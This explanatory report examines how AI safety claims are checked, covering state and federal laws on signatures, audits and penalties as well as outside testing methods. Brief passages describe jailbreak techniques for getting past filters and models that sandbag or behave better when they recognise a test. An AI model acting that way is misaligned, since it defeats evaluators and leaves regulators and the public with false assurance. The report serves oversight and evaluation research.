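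Other opponents described the clause accurately but still objected to it. NVCA (2024), the trade association for US venture capital firms, listed "potential imprisonment for misrepresenting a model’s capabilities" among the bill's "excessively harsh penalties". The dispute was over how severely to punish a deliberate lie. Brookings thought that lying about a safety protocol might warrant criminal liability, given the scale of the harms the bill addressed, even if the state seldom enforced it.

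### How much the August amendments gave up

Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explained the changes on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The amended bill created no new criminal liability, and existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency would apply to the statement of compliance. Brookings thought that dropping perjury "might not make much difference", because prosecutors rarely charge it and even more rarely win convictions. It saw the penalty mostly as a way to emphasise the need for truth.

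The argument is plausible, but the rarity of convictions is weak evidence for it. Prosecutions may be rare because intent is hard to prove, or because people who sign under penalty of perjury seldom lie. Even a small chance of prison may persuade an executive to ask more questions before signing. However, the amendment may not have removed every criminal risk. California's Penal Code separately makes it a felony to knowingly file a false "instrument" in a public office, although lawyers could dispute whether a statement of compliance is one.

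The new limit on civil penalties probably weakened deterrence more than the removal of perjury did. Under the July draft, the state could fine a developer for a false certificate once it proved the violation. Under the enrolled bill, it could do so only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Brookings called the limit the most significant amendment and noted that Anthropic had requested it.

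Suppose a developer spent $500 million on computing power to train a model, so that the maximum fine for a first violation was $50 million. If the state had a one-in-ten chance of discovering and proving a lie, the expected fine under the July draft was $5 million. If one lie in a hundred led to harm or an imminent threat, and the state proved every such case, the expected fine under the enrolled bill was $500,000. These numbers are invented, but the enrolled bill clearly lowered the expected fine, because most false safety claims would never cause a catastrophe. The state could still have sought a court order against a developer before any harm occurred.

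The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law. Calvin justified the change by saying that models behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. Courts have long experience with "reasonable care", so a signer would have had a better idea of what it meant. Brookings expected the change to bring more legal certainty but less rigour. Whether a developer had taken reasonable care depended partly on how its protocol compared with those of its rivals, so a company with weak tests could have defended itself by showing that its rivals' tests were equally weak.

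### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, mainly because it singled out models by cost and size. His objections had little to do with signed statements. In his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes at length, he warned of "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large system.

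In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Governor Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". But he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. Senator Scott Wiener, in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". Newsom then appointed a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for Wiener's next bill.

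### SB 53 bans false statements without requiring a signature

Newsom signed that bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires "large frontier developers" to publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The term covers developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with very large amounts of computing power. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, but no officer has to sign the report or the framework.

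Subdivision (e) of the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* instead bars frontier developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risks their models pose or how they manage those risks. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they have followed their frameworks. A developer has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was "reasonable under the circumstances".

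In some ways this is stricter than perjury. It covers blog posts and model reports as well as formal filings, and literally true statements that mislead as well as false ones. A developer that reports a correct score from an easier version of a virology test could therefore break it. The good-faith defence also requires the statement to have been reasonable, so a developer that sincerely believes a false claim can still be liable. SB 53 was in force when Anthropic published its "very low" risk rating in February 2026 without knowing that its bioweapon filters were off on some platforms. The Attorney General could therefore ask whether the error was material and whether it was reasonable to publish the rating without checking where the filters ran.

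The penalties are far milder, with a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, which the company pays. In the earlier example of a developer that gains $50 million by releasing a model early, lying would still be profitable after a single fine, even if the state were certain to catch the lie. The penalty clause, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes it, covers only large developers, although the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also applies to smaller ones.

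An earlier version of SB 53 set a maximum fine of $10 million and had no good-faith defence. Wiener accepted a lower maximum and a good-faith defence in September 2025 in response to opposition, and dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. Business groups still objected that a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" was excessive, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty.

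SB 53 relies partly on employees to expose false claims. Staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents may report a violation of the disclosure rules, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues. The company may not retaliate against them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These protections address a gap in older laws, because a company that ignored its own safety policy might not have broken any law that an employee could report. SB 1047 would have covered contractors, but the final amendments to SB 53 removed them, so outside testers and auditors have no protection under the Act.

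### New York's RAISE Act

New York softened its law in a similar way. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency rules and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with legislators, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

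From January 1, 2027, large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and the Attorney General can sue over false statements or missing reports. Developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office, but the statement mainly identifies the company and its owners. The Act does not appear to require any executive to certify, on oath or otherwise, that a model is safe or that the company followed its framework.

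### Who checks compliance?

Critics of SB 53 object that it gives the state no systematic way to check whether developers are telling the truth. Officials receive incident reports, employees' complaints and regular summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, but nobody has to compare these with the company's records. A developer's framework must describe its approach to using outside evaluators, and its report on each new model must state how far they were involved, but a developer could comply by truthfully reporting that it used none. Developers must keep redacted material for five years. SB 1047 would have gone further by letting the Attorney General see the unredacted protocol on request.

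Defenders reply that publication itself makes developers accountable. In a letter quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, Anthropic argued that SB 53 achieves "trust but verify" through disclosure, without the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It added that, without the bill, competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Senator Scott Wiener's office said the bill turns voluntary commitments into legal ones that bind every large developer.

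Published commitments give outsiders something to check. In early 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the accusation. But such scrutiny works best when two public documents conflict. Outsiders would not catch a false test score that a company reported consistently, or filters that nobody knew were off. An employee could disclose the false score, but only an inspection of the company's systems would be likely to reveal that the filters were off. Audit requirements have since reappeared in Illinois and in federal proposals.

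## How outsiders check an AI safety claim

Outsiders need a different check for each of the three parts of the bioweapon claim. They can test the model to check the measurement, inspect records and interview staff to check compliance, and examine the developer's reasoning to check the judgment.

### Repeating the developer's tests

The most direct check is to run the developer's test again. To check the virology score of 40%, an outside tester needs the questions, the exact prompts, the scoring rules and the same version of the model. A similar score suggests that the developer ran the test properly and reported the result accurately. The two scores will rarely match exactly, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

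Repeating every test is expensive. According to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, testers more often reproduce only the results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. The guide adds that repeat runs often expose mistakes in the original testing.

Rerunning a test cannot reveal that the developer chose the wrong one. Anyone who reran the easier virology test on OpenAI's o3 would have roughly matched OpenAI's score without learning that the harder version showed progress. Reviewers can look for this problem by reading the test's design and asking, for example, whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. But because they don't run the test themselves, they can miss errors in how staff carried it out.

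OpenAI asked outsiders to review its safety testing before it released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and someone who has them can train the model further. OpenAI had therefore tried to make the models as dangerous as it could, to estimate the worst a malicious user might achieve. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat this work, so the reviewers spent several weeks examining OpenAI's methods and results instead. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company changed its final procedure in response and published its reasons for rejecting other suggestions.

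### New tests and attacks on the safeguards

Outsiders can also design their own tests, which may reveal dangers the developer never looked for. For GPT-5 and an earlier product, ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave biology experts a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to answer any request, however harmful. The experts worked through their own scenarios from start to finish, then scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. This comes closer to measuring "meaningful help" than exam questions do, but it still relies on experts guessing what a novice could do with the answers.

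If the developer's claim depends on filters, testers need to attack the filters. They might rephrase a forbidden request, spread it over several innocent-looking messages or write a chemical's name in an unusual notation. One success refutes a claim that the filters block all dangerous help, but a failure may only mean the testers lacked skill or time. The Frontier Model Forum's guide also warns that the most dangerous attacks may emerge only after release, when many more people are trying.

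Testers must switch off a model's safeguards to measure its dangerous knowledge, but leave them on to measure what an attacker could get from it. A tester who has only the public version cannot easily tell whether the model lacks that knowledge or the safeguards are blocking it.

### Records, running systems and staff

Reviewers can check a developer's claim that it followed its safety framework by listing the framework's specific requirements and looking for evidence that each was met. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) describe this approach in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. The evidence might include organisation charts, internal reports, interviews and computer code. If the framework requires a virology test before release, the reviewer would look for a dated result for the final version of the model and check the training logs to see whether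 engineers kept training the model after the test. A company with a weak framework can pass such a review, so Homewood and colleagues treat whether the framework is adequate as a separate question.

Inspectors also need to know where the company runs its models, including internally. A test of Anthropic's public products would not have revealed that its bioweapon filters were off on the platforms its contractors used. An inspector with a full list of platforms could have sent each one a harmless message designed to trigger the filters.

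Finding out whether anyone had exploited the gap took much more work. The fault had also disabled the logs, so Anthropic had to search the original transcripts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people sent during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately attacked a model. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen exercise transcripts. An outside inspector would probably also want to read some transcripts that the model had not flagged.

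Interviews can reveal where practice differs from written policy, such as a test that staff rushed to meet a release date. Homewood and colleagues note that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not reported to senior managers. Others may say less than they know, especially if they doubt the interview is confidential.

Increasingly, staff may not know the answer either. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) report in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They propose that auditors choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI's help. If nobody on the team understood an important part, the company would have to pause that work until somebody did. They know of no existing scheme that makes such understanding a condition for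 continuing development. The problem also affects sworn statements, because an engineer who let an AI agent run the virology test could sincerely assure the chief executive that it went well without knowing what the agent had done.

### Reviewing a risk report against unpublished evidence

In a risk report, a developer uses many pieces of evidence to argue for an overall conclusion. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a very low but not negligible risk that Anthropic's models would act against their makers' intentions in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an independent review by METR.

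METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR reviewed the report as an outsider. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, the internal review, and samples of data from earlier tests. METR then used a checklist to ask Anthropic to confirm the assumptions on which its argument most depended. METR followed up in writing and in interviews with key employees, and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report or the evidence behind it. Because METR had both drafts, it could also tell the public whether the redactions hid anything important.

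The reviewers divided the argument into separate claims and graded the evidence and reasoning for each. Anthropic revised its report during the review, and METR's list of significant problems fell from six to three. METR agreed with the overall conclusion.

Reviewers examining the bioweapon claim in a similar way would ask why a score of 40% implies no meaningful help, and what score would have changed the company's mind. This method is better than any single test for assessing the judgment in a safety claim. But reviewers who work mainly from documents and interviews depend on the company for their evidence and may not be able to publish it; METR, for example, could publish its checklist but not Anthropic's answers.

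### What a clean result leaves open

Testers cannot prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, no matter how many of their attempts to elicit it fail. If a tester asks for dangerous help 300 times and gets none, the model might still give such help in up to 1% of attempts, at the usual 95% confidence level, and a determined attacker can make thousands of attempts. The 1% limit also holds only if the attacker asks in the same ways as the tester.

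The model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. It might hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it would in ordinary use. METR (2026) warned in March that such recognition might have weakened Anthropic's tests of how Claude Opus 4.6 behaves. Testers can look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning if the developer lets them see it, but a model does not always write down what influences its answers. Researchers have begun planting hidden flaws in models to measure how often auditors find them.

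Results also go out of date. A developer can change a model's risks without retraining it, for instance by loosening a filter or letting the model use a new tool. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each audit to specify the model version and safety settings it covers, and to lapse automatically when something important changes. An annual certificate for the bioweapon claim would be of little use if the developer updated the model every month.

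### What deeper access changes

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of access to a model. In one of these, black-box access, testers can send questions and read the answers. They may still get special versions of the model, such as a helpful-only version or one with its filters switched off, and testing these is much more informative than testing the public product.

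Grey-box access gives testers a partial view inside the model. They might see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. If the model gives a dangerous answer a probability of one in a thousand, a black-box tester might need a thousand attempts to see it, while a grey-box tester can read the probability directly. Grey-box testers may also be able to train the model further on their own data. If a little extra training brings out a dangerous skill, the model was probably close to having it already.

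With white-box access, testers can examine and alter all of the model's internal calculations. They can search for signs of knowledge that the model does not express, or change the calculations so that it stops refusing requests. Charnock and colleagues cite research that used such methods to find abilities that questioning had missed entirely. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers while testers do this work.

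Developers have reason to hesitate before giving outsiders access to word probabilities, which can help a competitor work out a model's size and design, or to a helpful-only model, which could be dangerous if someone malicious obtained it. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with secure interfaces, temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements.

Internal documents can show things that access to the model cannot, such as that the developer ran the virology test five times and published the lowest score, or that it tested only with the filters on. Companies sometimes offer a summary instead. In one evaluation, OpenAI assured METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it.

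What outside testers can find also depends on how much time they have. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, but outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only a week. In a week, testers can usually apply existing methods and find obvious problems. With longer, they can design new tests and repeat failed ones, although the developer may change the model before they finish.

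### The terms developers set

OpenAI says it uses outsiders for independent tests, reviews of its methods and trials by subject experts. By default, these outsiders get models that are ready for release or intended for the public, and OpenAI provides deeper access when it thinks the question requires it. For GPT-5, it gave testers early versions, some with fewer safeguards, and let several organisations read the model's written reasoning.

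The testers sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI says this review protects confidential information and ensures accuracy. It offers to pay all the testers, although some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results. Excerpts from its contracts show that the outputs of unreleased models are treated as confidential, so a tester who found that an unreleased model gave dangerous help would need OpenAI's written permission to publish the finding.

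The Frontier Model Forum says in its guide that outside assessments can complement a developer's internal safety work but not replace it, and that assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary". Auditors could reasonably object that they often cannot tell what is necessary until they have seen it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors free to widen an investigation as it proceeds, and to draw adverse conclusions if a company withholds information without good reason.

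### Four levels of assurance

Because audits differ so much in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to rate how much confidence an audit deserves. The costs and dates below are rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months on one system; black-box access with filters on or off, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safety documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000; possible now |
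| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; grey-box access, samples of training and test logs, interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample; secret systems; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year; possibly early 2027 |
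| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year; possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, an auditor of the bioweapon claim would run virology tests on the model with its filters off, but would largely accept the company's account of how it trained the model. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of the company's tests, check the logs for records of the original tests, and confirm that customers were using the version that staff had tested. These checks would probably reveal whether the company had carelessly tested an early version. They might miss a contractor platform that lacked filters, because the auditor might not have sampled it. At AAL-3, the auditor could examine every platform.

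Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers. It matches the best current practice and provides meaningful evidence beyond a company's self-assessment, although some other industries would not call such a limited exercise an audit. For the developers closest to the state of the art, they recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal, because it relies less on what the company says and covers more of its activities. They reason that deeper audits are justified where errors would do more harm or companies have strong incentives to cut corners. They do not yet recommend the two highest levels for anyone, since neither was feasible when they wrote.

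Audits at the recommended levels are better at catching mistakes than lies. AAL-1 auditors rely heavily on the company's written statements, and even at AAL-2 they assume the company is not actively deceiving them. A legal penalty for false statements to auditors would therefore be most useful at the levels developers are likely to adopt first.

### Proving that a test ran as stated

Cryptography and special hardware can reduce how much outsiders must trust the company. These methods prove that a computer ran a particular calculation, but they don't prove that a safety test measures danger.

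A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps its contents encrypted, so that even the machine's operator should be unable to read or change them. The chip also signs a record of the software loaded into the enclave. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test a model in an enclave without the developer or the auditor having to reveal their secrets. The developer sends in its encrypted model and the auditor sends in encrypted questions. The enclave runs the test, then publishes the score with digital fingerprints of the model and the questions. If the developer later serves the model from an enclave too, customers can confirm that they are using the version that earned the score. An auditor could use this method to rule out a mix-up between versions and to keep the developer from seeing the questions in advance.

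The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small model with 8 billion weights, on ordinary processors rather than the graphics chips (GPUs) that AI companies use. Processing 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar processors without one and $0.12 on a GPU. The compressed model also scored 51% on a general knowledge test, against 59% for the full version on the GPU. An audit that used compression could therefore understate a dangerous ability.

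Newer chips have removed most of this slowdown. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much enclave protection slowed a machine with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Well-configured models answered questions about 1–3% more slowly, and training slowed by 10–13%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and they did not measure security.

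Security may now be the larger obstacle. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that designers have moved towards faster enclaves, even when these are less resistant to physical attack. This matters for audits because the developer may own the building that houses the computers. Users must also trust the chip's manufacturer. Scale is another limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers enclaves better suited to small, well-defined checks than to whole training runs, which use hundreds or thousands of chips. Its statement that GPU enclaves cannot span several chips predates the B200 results, but those results came from a single machine. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried evaluations in GPU enclaves by January 2026, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

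Zero-knowledge proofs do not require trust in a chip maker. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It then expresses the model's calculation as a very long list of equations and produces a proof that it knows numbers satisfying all of them. Anyone can check the proof within seconds without learning anything about the weights.

Producing the proof is the hard part. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters would take about 18 days to prove, after 23 days of preparing commitments. That estimate assumes a separate proof for every token, but newer systems can prove a whole answer at once. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, list one commercial system that proves 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters. At that rate, a 2,000-token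 answer would take about 38 seconds. Of the published systems they list, only two have reported times for the same calculation without a proof, and for those two, proving is between 24 and about 1,000 times slower.

Researchers have also found ways to prove less. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves how well the finished model performs on text that an auditor chooses, rather than proving every step of training. This takes about 16 to 131 seconds per 512-token passage for models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the developer commits to all of the model's intermediate results but reveals only those along one path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof with an older system. One check could miss cheating elsewhere in the network, so an auditor would need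 to make many.

Xia and colleagues warn that a provider can choose weights that make a nominally large model do only the work of a much smaller one, and even a complete proof will still be valid. A developer could use this trick to deliberately weaken a model and then prove that it has a low virology score. To catch the substitution, an auditor would have to confirm that the model customers were using had the same commitment as the tested one.

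## Laws and bills that require an outside auditor

AI developers have mostly set the terms on which outside testers work. Illinois has passed the first US state law requiring frontier developers to hire an outside safety auditor, starting in 2028, and members of Congress have proposed stricter schemes. The July 2026 text of one of these, the FRONTIER Act, would require auditors to sign their reports personally but would not require any signature from the developer's executives.

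### Illinois and the audit of compliance

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same thresholds as in California. From January 1, 2028, these companies must publish a frontier AI framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the audit covers compliance with the Act and the internal controls behind it. Because the Act requires developers to follow their own frameworks, the auditor must check whether they did.

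The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act. Violations, including failing to have the audit done, carry penalties of up to $1 million for the first and up to $3 million for each later one.

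An audit of compliance is narrower than an audit of adequacy, so a company could pass a compliance audit and still release a dangerous model. Suppose the developer in the bioweapon example has a framework that requires staff to run the virology test on the version they plan to release, and to add filters if it scores above 60%. The model scores 40%. A compliance auditor finds the dated result, confirms the version and reports that staff followed both rules. An auditor of adequacy would also ask why the threshold is 60%, and whether exam questions reveal much about the model's ability to help a novice in a laboratory.

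Compliance is much easier to audit, because auditors can usually tell from records whether staff followed a rule. But a compliance audit gives developers a reason to make vague promises. Illinois limits this by listing topics that every framework must cover and by making developers publish and justify any material change within 30 days. The topics include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, though each developer chooses its own.

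An Illinois auditor would have had reason to look for Anthropic's missing bioweapon filters if the company's framework had promised filters on every platform, including those that contractors used. Without such a promise, the auditor might have found the gap only by treating a list of platforms as an internal control.

### Three tiers in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with four cosponsors from both parties. Obernolte's office describes it as part of a larger package, the Great American AI Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Congress has not passed the bill, and Trahan has since revised it. The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) would create an Under Secretary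 of Commerce for AI Security and impose more checks on bigger companies.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | None, but it must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Yearly audit of compliance with its own framework |
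| Very large | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over three years | The same audit, plus continuing assessment of adequacy by a licensed verifier |

The compliance audit resembles the one in Illinois. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, records, staff and systems, but the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor must also assess whether the developer has put senior people in charge of the framework and given them enough authority to carry it out.

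For very large developers, the bill adds a licensed independent verification organization, or IVO. The AI Frontiers essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which criticises the scheme, traces the idea to the scholar Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets", and to the writer Dean Ball. Fathom, a non-profit, turned Ball's version into model legislation. Supporters argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies building it, and that fixed rules go out of date. They expect competing private verifiers, licensed by the government, to set better standards and keep them current.

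### What the IVO has to judge

An IVO would assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as levels at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

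To assess the bioweapon claim, an IVO would have to estimate how likely the model was to contribute to an attack and weigh that against its possible benefits to medicine, science and everything else. A very useful model could pass with a level of risk that would cause a less useful one to fail. The bill gives no method for estimating either the risk or the benefits, so two careful IVOs could easily disagree.

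Each IVO would instead propose its own methods. A licence applicant must submit a plan listing the benchmarks and techniques it intends to use, and the Under Secretary must find that every element is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. Expert panels could advise on these decisions. The Under Secretary must also set minimum requirements for assessments and for developers' frameworks. This review of plans is in some tension with the case for private verifiers, because an official who can judge every element of a testing plan already has much of the expertise that government supposedly lacks.

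The reporting rules are stronger. The IVO must report at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic have kept a say over what outside reviewers publish. After receiving the report, the developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about any recommended fixes. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether this is enough. By day 30, the developer must send its own "post-assessment report" to the Under Secretary and publish the IVO's report with redactions.

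If the IVO concludes that new information undermines an earlier assessment, it must issue a supplemental report within seven days. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce a result. Both kinds of review cover the models a developer uses internally as well as those it releases.

A bad assessment would not stop a release, because the bill does not require developers to follow an IVO's recommendations, though it allows for regulations that would. If an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model by emergency order. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), defying such an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful defiance would be a crime. The maximum sentence is ten years, and the bill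 sets no prison term for any other offence, including lying about safety.

### The signature moves to the auditor

Under the FRONTIER Act, the lead compliance auditor signs to certify the audit results. The IVO's lead partner certifies that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, and that the IVO was qualified, had no conflicts of interest, and followed the regulations. This certificate is worded more strictly than a section 302 certificate under Sarbanes-Oxley because it has no equivalent of the phrase "based on my knowledge".

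No officer of the developer has to certify anything. The company provides the framework, the reports on new models, the registration statement and the post-assessment report without a named signer. SB 1047, as sent to California's governor, required signatures from both a senior officer and the lead auditor.

The penalties follow a different pattern from the signatures. Most of the fines fall on the developer, which signs nothing.

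| Document | Personal signature | What the bill punishes | Penalty in the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's report on a new model | None | A knowingly inaccurate statement or false impression, unless made in good faith and reasonable | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Developer's post-assessment report | None | Any material misrepresentation or omission | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
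| Developer's registration statement | None | False information | $10,000 per day |
| Compliance audit report | Lead auditor | Nothing specific to false statements by the auditor | None |
| IVO's assessment report | Lead partner | A knowing material misrepresentation or omission | No fine, but the IVO can lose its licence |

The ban on false statements about new models is weaker than the one in California's SB 53 because it covers only statements in the formal report that the company knows are false. Its good-faith defence adds little, since a company can hardly make a statement in good faith if it knows the statement is inaccurate. The rule for post-assessment reports is much stricter because it applies even if the company didn't know a statement was false, and it has no good-faith defence.

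The bill also requires a large developer to "comply with" its framework, and it penalizes breaches regardless of what the developer says about them or whether anyone knew about them. Suppose the bill had been law while Anthropic's filters were off, and the company's framework had promised filters on every platform. With each day counting as a separate violation, the maximum penalty for that period would have exceeded $300 million, even though nobody at the company seems to have known the filters were off.

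Daily penalties could make lying unprofitable. In the earlier example, a developer gains $50 million from an early release. If its breach lasted 200 days, the maximum fine would be $200 million. But lawyers could argue that a false statement in a report is a single violation, committed on the day of publication. The maximum fine would then be $1 million, and the developer would still profit from lying.

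Federal law already makes some of these lies criminal. Under section 1001 of Title 18, anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement, sworn or unsworn, in a matter before a federal agency can go to prison for up to five years. This would cover the reports that developers and IVOs send to the Commerce Department. Requiring an officer's signature would therefore mainly make lies easier to prove, rather than make more of them punishable. A dozen people may draft a company's report, and a prosecutor has to find one who knew it was false. A signature identifies someone who has read the report and vouched for it.

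### What an IVO risks by being wrong

The July bill would make licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophe involving a model they assessed, even if the IVO was careless. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by "willful misconduct", which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. People who lost only property could not sue the IVO. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from the law that shields makers of vaccines and other pandemic treatments. Under that definition, the IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowing that it had no justification, and in disregard of an obvious and very great risk.

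There is a reasonable case for some protection, because no firm could accept liability for a pandemic in return for an auditor's fees. But the immunity also covers ordinary negligence. A virology team that never checked which version of the model it was testing would be as safe from lawsuits as one that missed a danger nobody could have found. A cap on damages would have protected IVOs from ruin while keeping the threat of lawsuits as a reason to be careful. The immunity does not cover compliance auditors, who need no licence.

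The threat to an IVO's licence is more serious. The Under Secretary must revoke it if models the IVO verified turn out not to meet the standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to make. An IVO could lose its business over an honest error. This should encourage thorough work, but it also gives IVOs a reason to list every conceivable weakness, much as Andreessen Horowitz predicted of executives under SB 1047. If only two or three IVOs exist, officials may also hesitate to revoke a licence, because very large developers would struggle to find a replacement. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number and independence of IVOs.

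### Congress and the White House in December 2026

The original bill, H.R. 9925, stalled in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where the legislation database LegiScan lists it as pending (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that one cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the committee to take it up in September. He also wanted to add rules on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

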